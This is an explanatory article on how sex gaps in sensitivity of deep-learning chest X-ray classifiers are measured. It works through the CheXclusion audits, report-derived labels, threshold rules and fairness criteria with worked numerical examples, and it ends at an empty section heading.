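# Sex differences in the sensitivity of deep-learning chest X-ray classifiers

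## What chest X-ray classifiers do and what sensitivity measures

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that scores how likely a chest X-ray is to show each finding on a fixed list. The list usually includes fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and air in the space around a lung (pneumothorax). Current classifiers are deep neural networks trained on large archives of hospital images. A hospital would normally run one such model on all its patients, so it matters whether the model's sensitivity is the same for both sexes, meaning that it is equally likely to find a disease in a woman and a man who both have it. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported average gaps in sensitivity between the sexes from 0.045 to 0.190, depending on the dataset. A gap of 0.190 means that, out of 100 X-rays of women with a finding and 100 of men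 with the same finding, the model detects it in 19 more X-rays of one sex than of the other.

### From an image to a yes or no

The models in that audit have the usual design. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and passed it through a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network first trained on ordinary photographs. The last layer produces 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per label. The scores need not add up to 1, because one X-ray can show several findings. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mismatch between these scores and the known labels. The team trained on 80% of the images, tuned on 10% and tested on the last 10%, and kept all of each patient's images in the same part.

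The model gives each finding a score, such as 0.37 for pneumothorax, and calls the image positive for that finding when the score is at or above a threshold set by the developers. *CheXclusion* used the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning images (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct), and it was the same for women and men. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, reused most of these models and gave the network only the image, without the patient's sex. The auditor uses sex afterwards to sort the test images into two groups and count the errors in each.

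Newer models change the first half of this design. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 public image encoders, which are ready-trained networks that turn a picture into a list of 384 to 1,024 numbers, and fits a logistic regression to those numbers for each finding. Six encoders were trained on general images and seven on medical images. The output is still one score per finding, with one threshold for everybody, so errors are counted the same way.

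### Counting the errors

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of images with a finding that the model calls positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that the model calls positive. Class prevalence is the share of all images that have the finding. The invented counts below show all three for one finding at one threshold, in 100 women and 100 men with one image each.

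| | 100 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the finding | 20 | 30 |
| of these, model calls positive | 12 | 24 |
| of these, model calls negative (missed) | 8 | 6 |
| Images without the finding | 80 | 70 |
| of these, model calls positive (false alarm) | 8 | 14 |
| of these, model calls negative | 72 | 56 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 12 of 20 = 60% | 24 of 30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 14 of 70 = 20% |

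The sex gap in sensitivity is the female value minus the male value, here 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. A negative gap means the model misses the finding more often in women. Averages over many findings usually use the absolute gap, here 0.20, because a gap against women in one finding would otherwise cancel a gap against men in another.

Overall accuracy would hide the model's lower sensitivity in women. The model classifies 84 of the 100 women correctly (12 + 72) and 80 of the 100 men (24 + 56), so by accuracy it seems to do better on women. Most people in the table do not have the finding, so correct negatives make up most of the correct results. Sensitivity counts only the people who have the finding. However, a model that called every image positive would have a sensitivity of 100% in both sexes and no gap. The false positive rate would expose this failure. In the table, that rate is twice as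 high for men, who may have unnecessary examinations as a result.

All these rates depend on the threshold. Suppose the developers lowered it for the women until the model detected the finding in 16 of the 20 women who had it, instead of 12. The model would then also classify more women without the finding as positive, perhaps 16 of the 80 instead of 8. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, with one point for each possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the model classifies no X-rays as positive, to the top right, where it classifies all of them as positive.

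The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random image with the finding scores above a random image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every image with the finding scores above every image without it. The 20 women with the finding and the 80 without it form 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.82 would mean that the image with the finding scores higher in 1,312 of them.

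The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it cannot answer the question about the woman and the man. With the lower threshold, the women in the example would have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the same as the men have at the common threshold. Women and men could therefore share a single ROC curve, with an AUROC of about 0.82 for each, while the common threshold falls at a different point on that curve for each sex. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that two groups with the same AUROC differ in both sensitivity and false positive rate at a common threshold if one group's scores are higher overall.

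### Three public datasets

The early audits drew on three public collections of chest X-rays. The counts below are those in *CheXclusion*.

| Dataset | Hospital and years | Images | Patients | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 43.5% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 | 40.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 | 47.8% |

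Published dataset sizes vary slightly. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 224,316 images, and *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes one of 377,110. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first described 108,948 images with eight findings in *ChestX-ray8*. They later expanded the dataset to 112,120 images and 14 findings, and many papers call this larger release ChestX-ray14.

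*CheXclusion* presents the female share as a share of patients. But Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, counted 48,780 images of women among the 112,120 in ChestX-ray8, or 43.5%, so *CheXclusion*'s figure for at least that dataset is a share of images. The two shares can differ because the average patient contributes between three and six images.

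The datasets also differ in their patients and views. ChestX-ray8 comes from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital that admits people because an NIH institute is studying their illness. MIMIC-CXR covers people who came through an emergency department, and CheXpert mixes inpatients and outpatients. ChestX-ray8 has only frontal views, while the other two also include side views.

### Labels from radiologists' reports

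To calculate sensitivity, an auditor must know which images have the finding. Software labeled these hundreds of thousands of images, with some errors, by extracting findings from the reports radiologists wrote when they first read the X-rays.

The program that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert works in three steps. It first searches the summary section of a report for phrases that refer to one of the findings, using a long list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax", for example, is uncertain, and the program has to apply a rule for uncertainty before the rule for negation, or the word "exclude" would cause it to label the mention negative. Finally, it combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive for the whole report, and a finding the report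 never mentions stays blank. Johnson and colleagues ran the same program and a similar tool on the MIMIC-CXR reports. Wang and colleagues used other software and a different list of findings for ChestX-ray8, so the three datasets share only seven findings, plus the label "No Finding".

The extraction labels each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, but calculating sensitivity requires every X-ray to count as either positive or negative. For CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues kept the positive labels and counted the other three as negative. For some findings, most of the negatives therefore come from reports that don't mention the finding. Johnson and colleagues found that 19.8% of studies in MIMIC-CXR have a positive label for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and only 0.4% have an explicit negative. Uncertain labels can also outnumber positive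 ones. In CheXpert, 12.8% of studies are uncertain for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, and 6.8% are positive. Measured sensitivity is thus the share of X-rays with a clearly positive report that the model also calls positive. It does not cover disease that the radiologist missed or reported as uncertain.

"No Finding" means that the software detected none of the listed abnormalities in the report. In CheXpert, the program assigns it when no disease on the list is marked positive or uncertain. The label does not establish that the patient is healthy, and its meaning depends on the list. Fracture is on the CheXpert list but not the ChestX-ray8 list, so an X-ray with a broken rib can count as "No Finding" in one dataset and not in the other. The label covers 60,412 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray8 (54%), compared with 33% of studies in MIMIC-CXR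 and 9% in CheXpert. The proportion of X-rays showing disease can also differ in populations outside these datasets. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review of software that sorts X-rays without a radiologist, gives the prevalence of disease in chest X-rays as between 1% and 20%.

A model can learn "No Finding" as another label with its own score and threshold. A false positive on this label means the model has called a patient with disease clear. The main measure in the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues is the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with at least one finding that the model labels "No Finding". Missing a single finding does not always count as underdiagnosis. If a model overlooks an enlarged heart but flags the fluid next to it, its sensitivity for cardiomegaly falls, but the patient still goes on to a doctor as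 abnormal.

### Why a missed finding matters in triage

The harm from a missed diagnosis depends on how the hospital uses the model's output. In triage, the hospital uses it to decide which patients get attention first. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue in their 2021 audit that calling a sick patient healthy is potentially worse in triage than naming the wrong disease, because a clinician still sees the patient with the wrong label and can use symptoms and other tests to correct it, while a patient labeled healthy moves down the queue.

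A hospital study in Singapore gives an idea of the size of that drop. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists work through 1,054 chest X-rays in an order set by a commercial AI tool, which sorted them into critical, urgent, nonurgent and normal. Finished reports took 42 minutes on average for critical images, which included suspected pneumothorax, and 88 minutes for normal ones. A pneumothorax that the tool wrongly sorted as normal would have joined the slower group. The times were measured from the start of the radiologist's session, not from the patient's arrival, so the 46-minute difference is not a measured delay for any patient. The tool also helped to draft the reports, and reports on normal images took far less time than in the earlier session without AI, where they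 averaged 826 minutes. A missed patient in this setting therefore loses their place in the queue relative to a patient whose disease the tool recognised.

A miss does more harm when no radiologist reads the images that the software calls normal, the arrangement considered in the 2026 review of autonomous sorting. It then does not just delay the diagnosis, because nobody is due to look at the image later. If such a system were less sensitive in women, women with a disease would go home with a normal result more often than men with the same disease.

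### How the datasets record sex

All three datasets record each patient as male or female, but the source of that entry differs. According to the 2021 audit, patients reported their own sex in MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray8, while clinicians assigned it in CheXpert. The audit's account is uncertain for MIMIC-CXR, whose patient details come from a companion database of hospital records. The documentation of MIMIC's *patients* table describes the "gender" column as the patient's genotypical sex, though nothing there suggests that the hospital tested anyone's chromosomes.

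Papers carry over the confusion between sex and gender from dataset descriptions. Larrazabal and colleagues write "gender" throughout because the original description of ChestX-ray8 did, but add that "sex" may be more accurate, since X-rays show anatomy. *Sex Trouble* (2022), a critique of how medical machine learning handles sex and gender, uses the term "sex/gender slippage" for treating the two as the same when the data contain only one of them. This has a limited practical consequence for audits of X-ray models. The groups "women" and "men" are the two values of a database field that doesn't identify transgender or intersex patients, so an auditor can't calculate a separate sensitivity for them.

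## Choosing the measure and the decision threshold

An auditor must choose which error rates to compare, which threshold to apply and how to combine results across findings. For the same model, these choices can change the size of the gap between the sexes and sometimes which sex seems worse off. On ChestX-ray8, *CheXclusion* found lower sensitivity in women for 8 of the 14 findings. In their 2021 audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues retrained the same type of network on the same images, with "No Finding" as an extra label, and found a higher underdiagnosis rate in men.

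### Sensitivity and equality of opportunity

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated the sex gap in sensitivity, TPR(female) − TPR(male), for each finding. This gap measures how far a model departs from "equality of opportunity", a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In their example of bank lending, the same share of each group should get a loan among people who would repay, and the criterion sets no condition for people who would default. In a chest X-ray audit, patients with the finding correspond to people who would repay, and being flagged by the model corresponds to getting the loan, so the criterion requires equal sensitivity.

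Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well. They reject a third criterion, demographic parity, which requires the model to call the same share of each group positive regardless of who has the condition. In the invented counts above, 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men have the finding. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients, which would violate demographic parity but satisfy the other two criteria.

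An auditor needs only the label, the sex and the model's classification for each image to calculate the sensitivity gap, so someone outside the company can audit a commercial product without seeing its weights or training data. Different causes can produce the same three columns of data, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test limited to these columns can always tell those causes apart. A sensitivity gap shows that the model misses positive cases more often in one sex at that threshold, but finding out why requires other evidence.

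### When one sex gets lower scores

An example with normal distributions shows how sensitivity, the false positive rate and the AUROC can each give a different answer about the same model. Suppose that a model's scores for one finding have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 in men without the disease and 1.5 in men with it. (These are raw scores, before the model converts them to numbers between 0 and 1.) The difference between a random score with the disease and a random score without it then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a threshold of 0.7, men have

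- sensitivity = Φ(1.5 − 0.7) = Φ(0.8) = 0.788
- false positive rate = 1 − Φ(0.7) = 0.242.

Now suppose that the scores of all women, with and without the disease, are 0.3 lower. Their means are −0.3 and 1.2, which are still 1.5 apart, so the AUROC for women is also 0.856. At the same threshold, women have

- sensitivity = Φ(1.2 − 0.7) = Φ(0.5) = 0.691
- false positive rate = 1 − Φ(0.7 + 0.3) = 1 − Φ(1.0) = 0.159.

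The model's sensitivity is 0.097 lower for women than for men, so out of 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the disease, it misses 97 more women. Its false positive rate is 0.083 lower for women, so out of 1,000 healthy patients of each sex, 83 fewer women get a false alarm. An auditor who compared only AUROCs would report no difference, and one who compared only false positive rates would conclude that the model works better for women.

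Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found shifts of this type in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and argue that most of them make a model different for a group, not better or worse. That is a fair description of the model's ability to rank images, but it matters less to a woman with a pneumothorax, who is less likely than a man to have it detected at the common threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 for women would give both sexes identical rates. According to Hardt and colleagues, a score has no gaps at any threshold if patients with the disease have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do patients without it.

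The sensitivity gap can also miss a real difference. If women with the disease have the same scores as men with it, but healthy women score 0.3 higher than healthy men, a threshold of 0.7 gives a sensitivity of 0.788 in both sexes and a gap of zero. But the false positive rate is 0.345 in women and 0.242 in men, and the women's AUROC is only 0.802. The model separates sick from healthy women less well, and a larger share of healthy women would have unnecessary examinations. An audit that reports sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC for each sex would reveal both this problem and the earlier one.

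### Predictive value

Predictive value is the proportion of the model's positive or negative calls that are correct, which is what a doctor with a single result wants to know. In the invented counts, the model called 20 women positive, of whom 12 had the finding (60%), and 38 men, of whom 24 had it (63%). Among the patients it called negative, 8 of 80 women (10%) and 6 of 62 men (9.7%) had the finding. The predictive values are almost equal for the two sexes, although the model's sensitivity is 60% in women and 80% in men. The model misses a larger share of the women's cases, but fewer women have the finding, so the missed cases are few and are spread among more healthy women.

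Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this contrast in real data. Their 2021 audit also reports the false discovery rate of "No Finding", which is the share of patients classified as healthy by the model who are in fact ill. On this measure the model tended to favor women over men, but women had the higher underdiagnosis rate in three of the four dataset settings. The team attributes the reversal to differences in prevalence. When prevalence differs between the sexes, no imperfect model can have equal sensitivity, false positive rates and predictive values in both. A similar conflict applies to calibrated scores. An auditor therefore has to decide which measure matters most for the intended use, and a developer can almost always find a measure on which the model looks fair.

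### The underdiagnosis rate

The underdiagnosis rate suits triage, but it combines all the listed findings into one condition, so it cannot show which disease the model missed. It also depends on the mix of diseases in each sex. Suppose a model wrongly clears 40% of patients whose only finding is a lung lesion and 10% of those whose only finding is pleural effusion, regardless of sex. If half of the sick women and a fifth of the sick men have only lesions, and the rest have only effusions, the underdiagnosis rate is 25% in women and 16% in men, although the model detects each disease equally well in both sexes. The mix matters in practice because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were more common among underdiagnosed patients than among all sick patients, and pleural effusions less common.

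The opposite error, overdiagnosis, is measured as the share of healthy patients the model does not label "No Finding". In the 2021 audit, groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same inverse relationship for a newer type of model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have raised both rates, so the model must be selectively calling these groups healthy. Their argument rules out noise as the only cause. But a shift in scores at a common threshold, as in the example above, would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that the model is worse at recognizing disease in those groups.

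### How the threshold rule changes the gap

Researchers rarely have a threshold from clinical practice, so they set one with a rule applied to validation images. Many chest X-ray audits use the threshold with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, define it as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of positive calls that are correct. For the invented counts, with women and men together, it is 72 / (72 + 22 + 14) = 0.67. Correct negatives do not appear in the formula, which makes F1 popular for rare findings, where they would otherwise swamp everything else.

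The Youden index is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = TPR − FPR,

where specificity is the share of images without the finding that the model calls negative. For the same counts, J is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. The best threshold by this rule is the point where the ROC curve lies furthest above the diagonal, the line on which a coin toss would fall. As *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of cutoff rules for mental health questionnaires, points out, the rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equally important. In triage, where a missed pneumothorax usually does more harm than an extra look at a healthy lung, that is hard to defend.

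Other rules fix one of the error rates in advance. Lotfinia and colleagues set each threshold so that the model detects 80% of the validation images with the finding. Glocker and colleagues chose the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.20 in all patients together. According to *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, which follows the same rule, a fixed target makes it easy to see which groups deviate from it.

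The table applies each rule to the shifted-scores example, assuming equal numbers of women and men and the same prevalence in both. Only the threshold differs from row to row.

| Rule, applied to both sexes together | Threshold | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Sex gap | FPR, women | FPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.758 | 0.841 | −0.083 | 0.212 | 0.309 |
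| Highest Youden index | 0.60 | 0.726 | 0.816 | −0.090 | 0.184 | 0.274 |
| False positive rate of 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.691 | 0.788 | −0.097 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| Highest F1, prevalence 40% | 0.50 | 0.758 | 0.841 | −0.083 | 0.212 | 0.309 |
| Highest F1, prevalence 10% | 1.30 | 0.460 | 0.579 | −0.119 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| Highest F1, prevalence 2% | 1.93 | 0.233 | 0.334 | −0.101 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

The gap ranges from −0.083 to −0.119 for a single model with a single shift. A rule that fixes sensitivity at 0.80 fixes only the average, so the sensitivity for each sex still differs from 0.80. Only the F1 rule's threshold moves with prevalence. This rule produces an overall sensitivity of about 0.80 for a finding in 40% of images and about 0.28 for a finding in 2%. An audit that uses it for 14 findings therefore compares the sexes at 14 very different levels of sensitivity, and some of the variation between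 its gaps comes from the rule.

Lipton and colleagues explain why. If the scores are calibrated, so that 10% of the images with a score of 0.1 have the finding, the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the model can reach. In the last row of the table, that F1 is 0.25, so the rule flags every image with at least a 13% chance of disease. In the row for 40% prevalence, F1 reaches 0.73 and the cutoff is 37%. The cutoff applied to a patient thus depends on how common the disease was among the validation images and how well the model recognized it there, not on anything about the patient. The best reason to use F1 in a new audit is comparability, since both early audits by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used it and *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) still does.

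Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested the effect of the threshold rule on real images by training a model on VinDr-CXR, a dataset from two Vietnamese hospitals, and examining its five rarest findings. With F1 thresholds, the average miss rate for these findings was 0.507 in whichever sex the model missed more often. Using the same scores, they then chose thresholds that maximized sensitivity in the worst-off group while keeping at least 5% of positive calls correct. The miss rate for the worse-off sex fell to 0.157, but positive calls for the rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. Requiring 10% instead limited positive calls to 18.2 per 100 studies, and the average miss rate in all patients was 0.313, compared with 0.471 under F1.

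The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the test set has only 56 positive labels across the five findings and only 49% of its images have a usable entry for sex. The missing entries probably also explain why, after the change, the miss rate in the worse-off sex (0.157) was lower than the rate in all patients (0.269). On a much larger test set from MIMIC-CXR, the same change reduced the miss rate in the worse-off sex only from 0.912 to 0.795.

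The threshold that matters for patients is the one the hospital will use. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* therefore assesses differences between groups at the chosen clinical operating point, since a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. How much each error matters also depends on the task. *Bias in context* suggests that equal sensitivity is an important goal when doctors screen for cardiovascular disease, and that false positives deserve more attention when they decide on an invasive procedure. If the hospital's threshold is unknown, an auditor can calculate the gap between the sexes over a range of plausible thresholds and show how much it changes.

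### Signed and absolute gaps

A model for 14 findings has 14 sex gaps in sensitivity, and most papers reduce them to an average. The average of the signed gaps measures whether the model misses findings more often in one sex overall. The average of the absolute gaps measures the typical size of the gap for a single finding, whichever sex it favors. Suppose the gap is −0.19 for seven findings and +0.19 for the other seven. The signed average is 0 because neither sex is at a disadvantage overall, and the absolute average is 0.19 because the model is considerably more likely to miss each finding in one sex than in the other.

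*CheXclusion* gives the signed gaps for three findings in ChestX-ray8: −0.155 for consolidation, −0.079 for nodule and +0.047 for pneumothorax. Their signed average is −0.062 and their absolute average is 0.094. The two averages are closer here because two of the three gaps have the same sign. The absolute average is never smaller than the magnitude of the signed average, and the difference grows as the signs of the gaps become more mixed. Sampling error alone also pushes an absolute average above zero. A reader who sees only "average gap 0.19" cannot conclude that the model misses women more often than men.

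Many papers define the gap as the highest group value minus the lowest. For two sexes this equals the absolute gap, which doesn't show which sex has the higher value, so Lotfinia and colleagues separately report which group has the highest value and which the lowest. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* compares the best and worst of the subgroups formed by pairs of attributes. The difference between the best and worst of many subgroups is usually larger than the difference between women and men, so an auditor should not compare it with a sex gap from another paper.

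Some papers also count the findings with a negative gap, such as 8 of 14 for ChestX-ray8. This count shows the direction of the gaps but not their size, so −0.001 counts the same as −0.39. For the other two datasets, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left "No Finding" out of the count. This makes sense because higher sensitivity for that label means the model clears more healthy patients, so a negative gap doesn't mean the same thing as it does for a disease. An average over 14 labels that include "No Finding" combines missed diseases with failures to clear healthy patients.

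### Why the gap needs the sensitivity of each sex beside it

A model that detects 10% of pneumothoraces in women and 10% in men has no sex gap in sensitivity, and neither does a model that calls every image positive. Hardt and colleagues note that constant predictions satisfy even equalized odds. Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 can lead to such predictions. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model gives every image the same score, calling them all positive maximizes expected F1. The audit then shows no sex gap for a finding that the model cannot recognize.

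A developer can also shrink the gap by setting a threshold so extreme that the model is no longer useful. In the shifted-scores example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 3.5 reduces the gap from −0.097 to −0.012, but the model then detects only 1.1% of the sick women and 2.3% of the sick men. Lowering it to −1 reduces the gap to −0.008, but the false positive rates are then 76% in women and 84% in men. At a threshold of 3.5, the absolute difference in sensitivity is small, but the model is still about twice as likely to detect disease in a sick man as in a sick woman. For findings with low sensitivity, the ratio of the two sensitivities can therefore be more informative than the difference.

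*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for models that write radiology reports, where uniformly poor reports would give a small gap and a misleading impression of fairness. Its remedy is an "equity-scaled" score, the overall performance divided by 1 plus the gap. If this formula were applied to sensitivity, a model with an overall sensitivity of 0.80 and an absolute gap of 0.19 would score 0.80 / 1.19 = 0.67. A model that detects 67% of cases in each sex would get the same score, although it finds fewer sick patients overall. Reporting sensitivity separately for women and men, for each finding, distinguishes the two models.

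## Reading the first audits, including ChestX-ray8

*CheXclusion* found its largest average sex gap in ChestX-ray8, where the absolute gap averaged 0.190 over 14 findings. The next largest average was 0.072, in MIMIC-CXR. The paper's summary table lists the gaps but not the sensitivity for each sex, so interpreting them requires knowing how Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the models, how they defined a gap, and why their 2021 audit found more underdiagnosis in men in ChestX-ray8.

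### How the team trained and tested its models

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues posted *CheXclusion* in 2020 and published it in the proceedings of the 2021 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 on each of the three datasets and, for the published version, another on all three together. For each dataset they tuned the learning rate and then the random rotation of the training images to maximize the AUROC averaged over the labels. They calculated this AUROC for women and men together, so the tuning did not favor a small gap between them.

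The team then trained four more copies of each model, changing only the random seed. Each published gap is the mean over the five copies, with a 95% confidence interval. All five copies were tested on the same images, so the interval shows how much a gap changes when the model is retrained, but not the error from having a limited sample of patients. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce differences of about 0.01 to 0.04 between three patient groups in other published audits of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

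That error matters most for ChestX-ray8, which had the largest gap and the smallest test set, less than a fifth the size of the one for MIMIC-CXR. The team describes an 80/10/10 split, and the image counts for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert fit it. For ChestX-ray8, however, the 2021 audit, which reused the same split, lists 98,892 images for training, 6,855 for tuning and 6,373 for testing, or 88%, 6% and 6%. The age results show how few images some groups contained. For emphysema (damaged, overinflated lungs), *CheXclusion* reports a gap of 1.00 between the best and worst age groups in ChestX-ray8, which means the models detected every case in one age group and none in another.

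Poor training does not explain the sex gaps. The models reached an average AUROC of 0.840 on ChestX-ray8, close to the 0.849 of the best previously published model for all 14 findings. The AUROC for cardiomegaly, the finding with the largest sex gap, was 0.915, second only to hernia. The models were good at ranking images with an enlarged heart above images without one, at least in women and men combined. The team's table does not split the AUROC by sex, so it does not show whether the models rank one sex's images less well.

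### The gaps in each dataset

An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, covers the three separate datasets and gives a much larger average for MIMIC-CXR than the published version. The table shows both averages. Its smallest and largest gaps come from the earlier version, and its last column excludes the "No Finding" label.

| Dataset | Test images | Average absolute gap, earlier version | Average absolute gap, published version | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Diseases with lower sensitivity in women |
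|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 | 6,373 | 0.190 | 0.190 | mass, 0.001 | cardiomegaly, 0.393 | 8 of 14 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 36,421 | 0.123 | 0.072 | pneumothorax, 0.017 | "No Finding", 0.369 | 10 of 13 |
| CheXpert | 22,274 | 0.062 | 0.062 | edema, 0.000 | consolidation, 0.139 | 7 of 13 |

The model trained on all three datasets had an average gap of 0.045, and its sensitivity was lower in women for 4 of the 7 diseases that the datasets share.

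The earlier version gave an average gap of 0.123 for MIMIC-CXR, which the team later replaced with 0.072. The gap of 0.369 for "No Finding" raised the earlier average considerably, but the other 13 gaps would still average 0.104 without it, so gaps for some diseases must also have shrunk between the two versions. The change of 0.051 is five times the difference between the published averages for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which is a reason not to read much into the order of those two datasets.

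Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took the small gap in the pooled model as a sign that combining data from several hospitals could reduce bias. The comparison with ChestX-ray8 gives this little support, because only 10% of the 65,068 pooled test images come from that dataset, while 56% come from MIMIC-CXR and 34% from CheXpert. The pooled average also covers fewer labels, because the model learned only those that the three datasets share. A fairer comparison is with MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, where the average gap is 0.072 and 0.062, against 0.045 in the pooled model. Part of that drop could come from the choice of labels and the larger test set. Determining whether pooling helped the patients in ChestX-ray8 would require the pooled model's sensitivity on their images alone.

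### What the team counted as a gap

The definition of the averages leaves some doubt about their size. The methods section of *CheXclusion* defines the disparity for women as their sensitivity minus that of men, and the disparity for men as the reverse. The note to the summary table defines the gap for a finding as the distance between the disparities of the least and most favored groups. This works as expected for race or age, because the team measured each group against the median of all groups, so the distance between two groups' disparities is the difference in their sensitivity.

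With two sexes, the same calculation doubles the difference in sensitivity between women and men. Sensitivity for consolidation in ChestX-ray8 was 0.155 lower in women than in men. The disparity is therefore −0.155 for women and +0.155 for men, and the distance between the two is 0.310. If the team followed its definition literally, the average difference in ChestX-ray8 was 0.095, not 0.190, and the difference for cardiomegaly was 0.197, not 0.393. The averages for the other datasets would also be halved, so ChestX-ray8 would still have the largest.

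It is unclear from the text which calculation the team used. The three signed gaps given for ChestX-ray8 have an average size of 0.094, almost exactly half of 0.190. That fits the doubled version, but three findings out of 14 are too few to decide, and the plain version would be right if the other 11 averaged about 0.22. The appendix plot, which has a point for each sex and finding, can be used to check. The table gives plain differences if the two points for cardiomegaly lie near +0.39 and −0.39, and doubled ones if they lie near +0.20 and −0.20.

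### Whether women did worse overall

The published paper describes women as "universally the least favored subgroup" because women had the lower sensitivity for more diseases than men did in all four settings, as shown in the last column of the table above and the corresponding count for the pooled model. "Universally" refers to the four settings, not to every disease. In ChestX-ray8, men had the lower sensitivity for 6 of the 14 findings.

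A majority of this kind is easy to get by chance. If each finding were an independent coin flip, women would have the lower sensitivity in 8 or more of 14 findings with probability 0.40. For 7 or more of 13, as in CheXpert, and for 4 or more of 7, as in the pooled data, the probability is exactly 0.50. Women would have the majority in all three separate datasets about one time in ten, and one sex or the other would have it about one time in five. (The pooled data contain the same patients again, so they add little.)

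Only the MIMIC-CXR result stands out, because 10 or more of 13 would occur with probability 0.046 if the findings were independent, fair coin flips. This figure overstates the evidence. One X-ray can show fluid, a partly collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, and it then counts toward the sensitivity for all three. Chance variation in which patients are in the test set therefore affects several findings at once, which makes a lopsided count more likely than it would be with independent flips. MIMIC-CXR is also the most extreme of several datasets, and such a result will often look unusual by chance.

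The counts also give equal weight to gaps of very different sizes. In CheXpert, women did worse on seven diseases and men on six, and the gap for edema (fluid in the lung tissue) rounded to 0.000. If edema is one of the seven, a change of less than 0.001 in its gap would reverse the count.

The largest sex gap for ChestX-ray8 is 0.393, for cardiomegaly, but the text of *CheXclusion* does not specify which sex scored higher. Only the appendix plot shows this. In the earlier version, the plot's caption mistakenly names MIMIC-CXR as the dataset; its numbers (0.001 for mass, 0.393 for cardiomegaly and an average of 0.190) are those of ChestX-ray8.

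Without that direction and those of most other findings, the printed numbers do not show which sex was worse off on average. Fourteen gaps averaging 0.190 add up to 2.66. The five gaps of known size total 0.675, which leaves 1.985 for the other nine, none of which can exceed 0.393. If the table gives plain differences, the signed average could range from about −0.18, with all the large gaps going against women, to about +0.10, with as many of them favoring women as the count of 8 and 6 allows. If the table gives doubled differences, the range is −0.09 to +0.05. The published figures are compatible with a model that misses many more women than men or one that misses more men.

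### Underdiagnosis in the 2021 audit

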